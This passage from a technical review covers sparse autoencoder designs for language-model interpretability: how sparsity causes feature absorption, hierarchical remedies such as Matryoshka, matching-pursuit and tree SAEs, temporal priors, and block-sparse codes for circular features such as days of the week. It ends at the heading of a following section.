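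## Hierarchical dictionaries on language-model activations

Flat SAEs handle nested features, where one property is a special case of another, worse than merely correlated ones, because the sparsity penalty is lower for the wrong code. Several groups have designed SAEs to avoid this, and most of these designs, unlike the correlated Gaussian prior, have been properly tested on language models.

### Why sparsity merges a child with its parent

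An online post, *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, sets up the problem with two features, "animal" and "elephant". Give them unit-length directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles, and let each have strength 1 when present. No token mentions an elephant without mentioning an animal, so the activation is zero for a volcano, $g_1$ for a cat and $g_1 + g_2$ for an elephant. Two dictionaries reconstruct all three perfectly:

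| Atoms | Code for a cat | Code for an elephant | L1 cost of an elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ and $g_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $g_1$ and $(g_1+g_2)/\sqrt2$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty favours the joint atom. So does a count of active latents, which drops from 2 to 1.

A flat SAE can compute the sparser code. Suppose its encoder vectors are $g_1 - g_2$ for the parent latent and $\sqrt2\,g_2$ for the joint latent, and it clips negative values to zero. A cat then has the code (1, 0) and an elephant has the code (0, 1.41). The parent latent fires on every animal except elephants, which is absorption. If one animal token in five mentions an elephant, the parent latent's recall for "animal" is 0.8, even though its atom points exactly along $g_1$. The joint atom has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature.

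Two atoms are enough for this because nesting leaves only two kinds of nonzero activation. If elephants could appear without animals, the SAE would need a third atom. But large SAEs often have spare atoms, and then even independent features can merge, such as "red" and "triangle" into "red triangle". In a related failure called feature splitting, the general latent disappears and only the special cases remain.

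Absorption can also be partial. If the child's atom tilts towards the parent by an angle $\varphi$, the elephant's code becomes $1/\cos\varphi$ on the child and $1-\tan\varphi$ on the parent. The sum, which is the L1 penalty, falls steadily from 2 at zero degrees to 1.41 at 45. At 20 degrees it is 1.70, and the parent's strength has dropped from 1 to 0.64. So the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the L1 penalty, and training can move away from it in small steps. In real activations, the parent's and child's strengths vary from token to token, and a joint atom fits only one ratio between them, which somewhat limits the merging.

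### Absorption in language models

Detecting absorption in a language model requires knowing where the parent feature should fire. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used spelling, because anyone can check which letter a token starts with. They trained classifiers to predict the first letter from only $k$ latents of an SAE, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. If one more latent raised the F1 score by more than a set threshold, they counted the letter as split. In one example, a second latent clearly raised the score for the letter L but hardly raised it for N.

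The absorption test checks for tokens that start with a given letter but activate a latent for the particular word instead of the letter's main latents. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations, gives the letter's direction. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. Both trends fit the elephant calculation, since a wider dictionary has more atoms available for single words, and a tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of using one fewer.

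Spelling is a good stand-in for ground truth about which feature is the parent, because "elephant" starts with E by definition. The probe also shows that the letter is linearly readable from the activation, but not that the model stores it as a single feature. The tree is very shallow, with letters at the top and words below, so the test provides little evidence about hierarchies of meaning. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that absorption and splitting are also how flat SAEs typically fail in toy models with hierarchical features.

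### Nested prefixes

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It puts the latents in a fixed order and picks a series of prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which covers the whole dictionary. The encoder runs once. The decoder then reconstructs the activation from the first $m_1$ latents alone, from the first $m_2$ alone and so on, and the loss adds up all the errors:

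$$\mathcal L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|x - \hat x_{1:m_i}\big\|_2^2 + \text{a term that revives dead latents}.$$

Early latents have to be useful without any help from later ones, which pushes them towards general properties.

In the elephant example with prefixes of one and two latents, this penalizes absorption. If the animal latent stays off for elephants, the first prefix reconstructs nothing for them and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 for separate atoms. The difference outweighs absorption's L1 penalty saving of $0.59\lambda$ unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7. This assumes that elephants are a minority of the animals mentioned. If most animal tokens were about elephants, putting the joint atom first would lower the loss.

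The prefix loss has a bias of its own, however. The first latent reconstructs more by itself if its atom leans a little towards the child. Leaving the sparsity penalty aside, the total error is lowest at a tilt $\theta$ with

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{\text{number of elephant tokens}}{\text{number of other animal tokens}}.$$

If one in five animals is an elephant, the tilt is 7 degrees. If the parent has several children, the children's atoms also tilt slightly away from one another.

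Bussmann and colleagues ran a toy test on a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a child could occur only with its parent. The flat SAE's parent latents were inactive whenever a child fired. The Matryoshka SAE's latents followed the true features, and its atoms matched the true directions apart from small leftover overlaps, much as expected from the tilt. The conditions were favourable. There were as many latents as features and no more features than dimensions, so there was no superposition, and Bussmann and colleagues tuned the sparsity to its true average.

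### Sequential selection

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an old algorithm from signal processing, which builds the code one latent at a time:

1. Start with a residual $r$ equal to the activation, less a constant offset.
2. Take the inner product of $r$ with every atom and select the atom with the largest.
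3. Use that inner product as the latent's strength, and subtract the atom times its strength from $r$.
4. Repeat with the new residual.

After each round, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected, so the next atom captures part of the activation that this one did not. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits trees in which features on different levels are orthogonal but siblings may overlap. A flat encoder computes all its latents at once from the original activation, so overlapping siblings interfere with each other.

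Sequential selection doesn't by itself prevent absorption. With the atoms $g_1$ and $(g_1+g_2)/\sqrt2$, the algorithm selects $g_1$ for a cat (inner product 1, against 0.71 for the joint atom) and the joint atom for an elephant (1.41, against 1 for $g_1$). Each takes one round, whereas an elephant takes two with the true dictionary, so any pressure to use few rounds again favours the joint atom.

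Costa and colleagues ran a toy test on a variant of Bussmann and colleagues' tree. It had 11 top-level features, three of which had three children each, for a total of 20 features. The L1 and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE avoided it in only some runs, and gave siblings negative cosines. Matching pursuit recovered the true dictionary when siblings had a cosine of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly captured the overlap between siblings, and at 0.9 it separated the levels but lost the overlap.

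The comparison was slightly uneven because Costa and colleagues held the other SAEs to the true average of 1.36 active features, but let matching pursuit run until it had explained nearly all of the input or its set of latents stopped changing. Matching pursuit faced no penalty for using a second atom, which may explain some of its success. Feature strengths in these data also varied independently, so a joint atom would have left an error.

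### Trees built into the dictionary

Neither a Matryoshka SAE nor a matching-pursuit SAE records which latent is the child of which. Three other designs do.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to every atom of an ordinary TopK SAE. They took the idea from earlier work on the geometry of concepts in language models, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. These distinguishing parts lie in a space of few dimensions. Accordingly, each top-level latent $j$ has one matrix that projects the activation down to four or eight dimensions, a small SAE that works there, and another matrix that maps the result back up:

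$$\hat x = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k}\Big(z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x)\Big).$$

The small SAE runs only if its parent is among the top $k$, so a child cannot fire without its parent. When it runs, it keeps only one of its 16 or 64 latents. The loss also includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, at a tenth of the weight, so that parents represent meaningful features rather than only switching their children on.

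*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows more than two levels. Every latent either has a parent on an earlier level or is attached to a common root, and the model sets a latent to zero whenever its parent is off. The loss is essentially the Matryoshka loss with levels as prefixes. Fixing the tree in advance would leave many children under parents that rarely fire, so Cao and colleagues reassign dead children during training, at first every 3,000 steps, to the parents with the most accumulated error per child. Reassignment ignores meaning, so a child has to acquire a meaning related to its new parent's afterwards, by learning what is left to explain on the tokens where that parent fires.

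In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and link each latent to the most similar one in the next smaller SAE. They redo the links every 5,000 steps and leave the least similar 20% without a parent. The result is a "forest" of many separate trees. Write $f_i$ for a latent's contribution to the reconstruction, that is, its strength times its atom. An extra loss term pulls a parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's:

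$$\Big\|f_{\text{parent}} - \sum_{\text{children}} f_{\text{child}}\Big\|_2^2 .$$

During training they also replace a random 5% of the parents with their children, so that the two become interchangeable.

The forest uses "child" differently from Muchane and colleagues and Cao and colleagues. In their work, a child adds to its parent, so an elephant is the animal atom plus an elephant atom. In the forest, each SAE reconstructs the activation by itself, so the elephant latent in the larger SAE has to carry the animal part too. Its best atom combines both parts, and other latents cover the remaining animals. Luo and colleagues accept this deliberately. They regard feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy in the model and use it to build the tree.

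### Results on spelling

All five designs have gone through some version of the first-letter test.

| Design | Tested by | Model and layer | Baseline | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | rate of 0.05 against 0.49 |
| Matching pursuit | Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | TopK | worse than the baseline |
| SAE with attached SAEs | Muchane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | TopK | lower, and rises more slowly with width |
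| Tree SAE | Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | TopK, Matryoshka | better than TopK, close to Matryoshka |
| Forest | Luo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | separately trained SAEs | score of 0.922 against 0.844 (higher is better) |

The most striking result comes from comparing a Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE, each with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. The rows of the table are not comparable with one another, because the layers, dictionary sizes and scoring all differ.

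The matching-pursuit row shows that success on a toy test may not carry over to a language model. Matching pursuit recovered the synthetic tree best but did worse than a flat SAE on GPT-2, even though it reconstructed the activations better than any of its rivals. Costa and colleagues had tested it on language only briefly, using a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. They measured reconstruction error, the overlap between atoms and the variety of latents that fire together, but had no labelled features to compare with. They did not present the design as a better general-purpose SAE, and cautioned that its assumptions may fit some representations poorly.

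Dictionary size may explain part of the improvement in the other rows. Luo and colleagues' baselines, which have no hierarchy, score 0.988 at 2,048 latents and 0.844 at 16,384, so small flat SAEs absorb very little. A Matryoshka SAE contains a small SAE in its first prefix and uses it heavily. When Cao and colleagues trained one with 24,576 latents and 32 active, about 21 of the active ones came from the first 1,536. The design is meant to keep general latents intact in this way, so this is not an objection to it. But a low absorption rate shows only that the letter latents have survived, not whether the later latents are their children.

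The forest's results fit this reading, since it scores 0.983 at 2,048 latents, slightly below its baseline, and has an advantage only in the larger dictionaries. On the other measures, at 16,384 latents, it does better on probing for labelled properties, does slightly worse on removing spurious correlations, and explains practically the same share of variance.

### Other stand-ins for the truth

Spelling cannot show whether a dictionary has found a hierarchy of meaning, so the same groups also used other evidence. Bussmann and colleagues examined a model trained on children's stories. In a flat SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still fired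 on those names. The researchers judged this by reading the examples themselves, which is convincing in this case because Lily is clearly a female name, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

Muchane and colleagues looked for duplicate latents across languages. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. The differences they report imply that English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE, against 3.1 in the flat SAE. The comparison reasonably assumes that a translation should activate the same features, but it tests whether top-level latents are general, not whether the children belong under them. For the hierarchy itself, they offer examples and a small-scale trial on the model's output vectors for single words,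 which are easy to inspect.

They also report much better reconstruction than the TopK baseline. Both models keep 32 top-level latents, but in the hierarchical model each can also activate a child, giving up to 64 active latents. The extra latents alone should account for some of the gain, but they argue that these latents are tightly constrained because each depends on its parent.

Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether each linked parent and child in their forest had a valid hierarchical relation, based on text that strongly activated each feature. Pairs from the forest passed more often than pairs that the researchers had linked after training ordinary SAEs separately. The firing of parents and children also matched more closely in the forest. The measure of mismatch rose from 21.3 to 29.7 without the extra loss term, but only to 22.2 without the random swaps. The loss trains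 for this match, so the result confirms that the training worked. The language model's judgments are a more independent test, but they depend on how plausible it rates a relation from a few excerpts.

### Firing together and being a kind of

If elephants are a kind of animal, the elephant feature can fire only when the animal feature does. Cao and colleagues use the term activation coverage for the share of a child latent's firings on which the parent is also active. They show that even unrelated latents can have perfect coverage, so this firing pattern alone doesn't establish a hierarchy.

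One example is a latent that fires on 20% of all tokens and has no clear meaning. Its atom resembles the direction along which the activations vary most. Most of the more specific latents have perfect coverage under it, so this criterion would make it their parent. Correcting for how often it fires wouldn't solve the problem, because an unrelated latent should have a coverage of about 0.2, and perfect coverage is five times that.

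In a second example, the parent fires less often and responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Coverage assigns it three children. Two are sensible special cases, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is only weakly active on those political words, but coverage counts any value above zero. This example comes from a Tree SAE, whose gates may encourage such pairs because a parent that fires faintly on political words allows a useful political child to activate. But Cao and colleagues found a similar pair in a Matryoshka SAE, with a coverage of 0.98.

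In Muchane and colleagues' model and in Tree SAEs, gates prevent a child from firing without its assigned parent. Coverage in these designs is therefore no evidence about what the language model represents.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that both atoms help to reconstruct the child's concept. They train a linear probe to tell the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens, and take the probe's direction $d^*$ as the true direction of the concept. The score for a pair is the smaller of two cosines:

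$$S = \min\big(\cos(d^*, d_{\text{child}}),\; \cos(d^*, d_{\text{parent}})\big).$$

This rejects the political latent and the one that fires on everything. Direction alone isn't enough either, because for a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the probe than the time latent was. Only coverage could rule out the prefix latent.

In the elephant example, the correct pair scores 0.71 if $d^*$ is the sum of both features, but zero if $d^*$ is the pure elephant direction $g_2$, because the animal atom is orthogonal to $g_2$. So the test works only if the probe picks up the animal part along with the elephant part. The probe also gets its labels from the child latent, so if that latent mixes features or misses some cases, the "true" direction will have the same fault.

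Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents per SAE and counted a pair as valid if both atoms were among the five closest to the probe. By this standard, Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than the other designs. However, Cao and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their loss pushes parents and children towards this condition, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-2's own features. Even with this push, some assigned pairs fail the test.

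A pair can pass both tests without the child being a kind of the parent. Muchane and colleagues' examples include "divorce" under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area". These groupings are sensible, but neither child is a kind of its parent. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, allow for such pairs by defining a child more loosely, as something more specific within the scope of its parent, so a tennis racket can come under tennis. They list seven requirements for this looser relation, only one of which is that the child implies the parent. The others include that the child should be more specific than the parent, that siblings should resemble one another, and that an active parent should often have an active child.

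Two of their requirements concern strength and can reveal damage that coverage misses. On average the parent should be at least as strong as the child, and their strengths should rise and fall together. When the child's atom in the elephant dictionary is tilted by 20 degrees, the animal latent still fires for every elephant, so coverage is perfect, but the animal latent's strength is 0.64 and the child's is 1.06. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. With full absorption, the animal latent never fires for elephants, so the pair has a coverage of zero although an elephant is an animal. In the latents of a flat SAE, coverage can therefore miss true pairs as well as accept false ones.

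Grandien and colleagues applied their requirements to SAEs trained on visual data. They found a basis for sensible hierarchies but also both kinds of absorption, including in SAEs designed to impose structure. Luo and colleagues' language-model forest has a related flaw, in that some child features fire without their parents. Luo and colleagues could not tell whether the method caused this or whether those activations have no hierarchy.

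## Priors over time and over groups of features

Tree-shaped priors relate latents that fire on the same token. Flat SAEs also do not model relations between tokens and cannot represent several atoms as parts of one feature. Researchers have measured both kinds of structure in language models and built priors based on them.

### Independence across tokens

The prior of a flat SAE treats tokens as independent:

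$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t).$$

Lubana and colleagues argue that this fits language badly, because topics persist from one token to the next. The prior also uses the same distribution at every position, so the expected number of active latents is the same early and late in a text, even though context accumulates.

The prior still allows a "chess" latent to fire on neighbouring tokens. As with correlated latents, the prior matters mainly when an activation does not clearly determine its code. The sparsity limit can also matter, because a TopK SAE must use the same number of latents on every token, while the other three common designs can use more on later tokens.

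### Measurements on activations

Lubana and colleagues looked for structure over time in Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They first took the activations at position $t$ from $M$ different texts, scaled them to unit length and put all pairwise cosines into a matrix $G_t$. Their measure of dimension is

$$U(t) = \frac{M^2 - M}{\|G_t\|_F^2 - M},$$

which is one divided by the average squared cosine between two different texts. If activations spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, that average is $1/r$ and $U(t) = r$.

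In both models, $U$ rose steadily along the text but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled positions within each text. They take this as a sign that later activations need more concepts to explain them. But $U$ measures how much texts differ from one another, not how many features are active on a token. If every activation contained exactly one feature, drawn with equal probability from $r$ orthogonal features, $U$ would be $r$ even though L0 would be 1. The rise in $U$ is therefore compatible with a constant number of active features per token.

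They also found that the similarity between a token and an earlier one depends on the position in the text as well as the distance between them. The activations are therefore non-stationary, meaning their statistics change along the text.

Finally, they projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 22%. A stricter control would use activations from 500 tokens of an unrelated text, which should explain more than random directions because all activations vary mostly along the same few directions. Projection also fits its weights to the current activation, so the result measures how much the activation overlaps with its context rather than how well it can be predicted from that context.

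### Splitting off the predictable part

Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that resembles the context and a part that is new. (Lubana and colleagues call it a Temporal SAE in the conference version, a name that another method also uses.) It works as follows:

1. Compute a provisional code for every token so far, by taking the inner product of its activation with each atom and clipping negative values to zero.
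2. Use an attention layer to compare the current token's provisional code with the earlier ones, and give each earlier token a weight.
3. Mix the earlier codes according to these weights. The result is the predictable code.
4. Subtract the predictable code's reconstruction from the activation, and encode the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK. The result is the novel code.
5. Reconstruct the activation from the sum of the two codes, with a sparsity limit on the novel code only.

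Only the novel code now has a prior that assumes independence over time, and Lubana and colleagues accept that even this assumption may be wrong. The term "predictable" is imprecise, because the current activation helps to choose the weights.

The loss doesn't fix how much the predictable and novel codes should each explain, and the two compete during training. On Llama, the novel code often took over suddenly and made the predictable one useless, until Lubana and colleagues switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a late layer, the novel code still came to dominate. They suggest that flat SAEs may have the right prior for late layers.

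### Results against flat SAEs

On Gemma 2 2B, Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance on web text, and they were within a percentage point on stories and source code. The comparison favors Temporal Feature Analysis, because its predictable code has no sparsity limit and so adds capacity.

To test whether the codes capture slow changes, Lubana and colleagues split the activations along a story into low and high frequencies. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with the pattern in each code:

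| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

They also had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of scene and label the events. The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Flat SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word, so all instances of "and" in a story ended up close together.

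Averaging alone could explain these results, since the predictable code is a weighted average of earlier codes and averaging makes almost anything smoother. The natural control would be a running average of a flat SAE's latents, but the comparisons use each token's latents separately.

A test on misleading sentences is harder to interpret. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, with 50 unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". They expected a good code to show about the same similarity between subject and verb in both versions, and a higher similarity between verb and object. The predictable code's subject–verb similarity was 0.47 in one version and 0.44 in the other, while BatchTopK's was 0.05 and 0.44. But every code, including those of the flat SAEs, showed the expected higher similarity between verb and object.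 It is also not obvious that a code should ignore the difference between an ambiguous sentence and a clear one.

The best evidence comes from a structure that the researchers chose themselves. They assigned familiar words to the nodes of a small graph and gave Gemma a 500-step random walk on it. The model began to predict neighbouring nodes, and the graph's layout was much clearer in the predictable code than in any other. The researchers then replaced the final token's representation with that of another node. With the predictable code, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied for only four of nine target nodes, but no other code allowed such edits. Averaging alone doesn't explain this result.

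### Rewarding smoothness directly

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler prior. It divides the latents into high-level and low-level sets, and adds a loss that makes the high-level latents similar on adjacent tokens. The loss also makes them differ between unrelated samples, since otherwise they could become constant.

Smooth latents are therefore expected, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out when comparing methods by the largest jump each latent makes between neighbouring tokens. The slow latents in its own model are smooth only because the model accumulates their values over time. Before accumulation, their values at each token are less smooth than those of the baseline.

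Smoothness may also be the wrong assumption for many features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual latents commonly fire at scattered positions rather than on adjacent tokens. Its method instead trains on the average activation over a whole span. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also objects that an SAE with a smoothness term still learns to reproduce individual token activations. Scattered firing is less of a problem for an attention layer, which can draw on a relevant token from far back.

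### Features without a single direction

Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the circle in Llama 3.1 8B too, along with curved arrangements for colours, temperatures and other quantities. They call such a curve or surface a manifold.

Take two unit directions $u$ and $v$ at right angles, number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and let day $j$ have the activation

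$$x_j = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\big)\,u + \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\big)\,v.$$

The projection onto $u$ is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. No single direction in the plane gives the order of the week, because every projection rises and falls over the week. Any other perpendicular pair of directions in the plane describes the circle as well as $u$ and $v$ do, so only the plane can be recovered.

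A flat SAE can reconstruct the circle in several ways. With one atom per day, each day needs one active latent and has an L1 penalty of 1. With four atoms along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, Tuesday needs two latents and has a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a separate atom for each day. For a continuous quantity such as hue, a single active latent leaves an average error of 5% with eight evenly spaced atoms and 1.3% with sixteen, so a wider SAE tends to divide the circle into smaller pieces.

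### Block-sparse codes and subspace recovery

A block-sparse code divides the latents into blocks of $b$ and applies the sparsity limit to whole blocks:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ is a small set of active blocks, $D_g$ has $b$ perpendicular unit-length columns, and $z_g$ holds $b$ numbers of either sign. For the days of the week, one block with columns $u$ and $v$ is active whichever day is present. The length of $z_g$ indicates whether a day is present, and its direction indicates which day. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a whole colour circle switches on as one atom.

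Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive this code from a spike-and-slab prior. Each block is off with probability $1-p$, and otherwise its code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. For a fixed dictionary, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\tfrac{1-p}{p}\,\mathrm{vol}_R\Big),$$

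where $\mathrm{vol}_R$ is the volume of the ball. For a two-dimensional block with $R = 1$ that is active on 1% of tokens, $\lambda$ is about $5.7\sigma^2$. The exact minimum is too expensive to compute in general, so two of their three encoders simply keep the $k$ blocks with the largest norms. The prior ties latents together within a block but still treats different blocks, and different tokens, as independent.

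MMCS and MCC are misleading for such codes. Suppose a learned block spans exactly the right plane, but its two atoms lie at 45 degrees to $u$ and $v$. Recovery is perfect, yet each atom's best cosine is only 0.71. A suitable score has to ignore rotations within a block. If the columns of $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the true $k$-dimensional subspace, and those of $B$ do the same for the learned block, one such score is

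$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|A^\top B\|_F^2 .$$

The score equals 1 for the rotated block, and 0.5 for a plane that contains $u$ but is perpendicular to $v$. A random block scores $b/d$ on average, and a block as large as the whole activation space always scores 1, so the score means little without the block size. The recovery guarantee in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise applies to a feature's subspace, not to its atoms.

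Even a perfect subspace score doesn't identify the feature completely. Two unrelated one-dimensional features could lie in the same plane as the circle formed by the days of the week, and one block would reconstruct them just as well.

Fel and colleagues tested their designs on synthetic sums of circles, spheres, other curved shapes and single directions. They matched each true feature to the block whose firing best predicted it, and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. Their three designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The data were generated in the way the prior assumes. The scoring probably also favours blocks, because a single atom can explain at most half the variance of a circle.

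Their tests on real networks all used vision models. In DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in the fewest bits. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier known to have neurons for curves at different angles, one block stayed active for curves at every angle, whereas each flat SAE latent covered a narrow range. This is a relatively strong test because the researchers drew the curves and knew their angles. Two later studies also used models other than language models. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) studies image models and uses labelled objects as stand-ins for unknown concepts, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) studies robot controllers.

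### Manifolds in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues tested existing SAE designs, rather than block-sparse ones, on a language model. They say an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it and the group has no more atoms than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. They call the alternative tiling, where different latents cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling can be shattering, where the parts hardly overlap, or dilution, where many redundant latents overlap.

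They trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each known manifold, they added atoms one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's dimension, which they interpret as dilution. Their definition of dilution is slightly too strict, because an SAE whose latents cannot be negative needs at least three atoms for a circle around the origin, one more than the two dimensions the circle spans. But one extra atom doesn't explain the whole excess.

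Bhalla and colleagues' result for years is more ambiguous. Most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that fired on years in a particular decade. The paper counts these latents as fragments of one manifold, but the model might represent digits and decades separately, in which case the split would be correct.

They also tried to put the fragments back together. They used labels to help select three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, then checked which measure of similarity grouped them correctly. Cosine similarity between atoms failed. Measuring whether latents fire together worked better, as did an Ising model, which estimates the direct tendency of each pair to fire together or exclude each other. Latents for Monday and Tuesday exclude each other, so a correlated prior estimated from a flat SAE would separate two parts of the same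 circle if it grouped only positively correlated latents.

### The regions an encoder can detect

The fragments partly reflect the shape of the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent's receptive field as the set of activations on which it fires. In an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These latents can isolate only features that a flat boundary separates from the rest. In a TopK SAE, a latent's weighted sum must also exceed those of most other latents, which makes its receptive field wedge-shaped. TopK suits features that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents.

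In the week example, a threshold of 0.8 along $u$ separates Monday from the other days. But no single latent of this kind can detect that some day is present. The seven points average to zero, so any half-plane that contains them all also contains the origin, which is where the activation lies when no day is present. The norm of a block does detect it. (A real model may add a common "day" direction to all seven, which would help the flat SAE.)

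In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) first tested this on clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, the best L1 and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of at most 0.5, compared with 1 for a separable cluster. The latents did fire on the difficult cluster, although Hindupur and colleagues write that a latent "will never activate" for a concept outside its encoder's limits. Their F1 was low because they also fired on other clusters. In a second test, with clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension.

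The group then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the activation and a learned point. It reached an F1 of 1 on both the easy and the difficult cluster. It also reached an F1 of 1 on a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar that has English word order and determines each token's part of speech. L1 and JumpReLU scored lower on that transformer. SpaDE also had the best latents on DINOv2, a vision model.

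The concepts in all these tests are mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Each token in the grammar has one part of speech, but an activation in superposition is a sum of many features, and each extra feature moves it away from the learned point. Fel and colleagues found that a method that assumes one component per activation scored 0.38 on their synthetic sums, and that adding its components together raised the score to 0.88.

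The evidence about receptive fields for ordinary text comes from Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs on Llama. They coloured the space around the days of the week by which latent was most active. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle and the L1 SAE divided it along flat boundaries, although both were trained on the same model.

### From measured structure to features

These measurements justify trying the priors, but a benchmark cannot count a latent as one of the model's features just because it has the measured structure. Many different dictionaries can have it. A quadratic penalty on changes over time, for example, adds up to

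$$\sum_i (z_{i,t} - z_{i,t-1})^2 = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2^2,$$

which stays the same if the code and its atoms rotate together. Like the Gaussian prior, it cannot distinguish two features from two mixtures of them. Different timescales can help. If two independent features of equal variance have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between neighbouring tokens, both equal mixtures have a correlation of 0.7, so a method that fits a separate timescale to each latent could in principle tell them apart. If both features have a correlation of 0.9, so do the mixtures.

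The same ambiguity affects Lubana and colleagues' predictable code. It uses about 2,000 atoms but varies in only 20 to 30 effective dimensions, so many combinations of atoms could produce nearly the same reconstruction. Most of its successes concern similarities between whole codes, and rotation also leaves those similarities unchanged. The individual latents they present as readable come from the novel code, which has an ordinary sparsity limit.

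Interventions can help show whether a model uses the structure found in its activations. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the model uses this arrangement of days, but they located the days using labelled prompts rather than a learned dictionary. Fel and colleagues steered along learned blocks, but in the image generator SDXL. To run the corresponding test in a language model, researchers would learn the blocks without labels, then check whether moving activations within a block changes the output as expected from the known variable.

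## SynthSAEBench and other synthetic tests with known features

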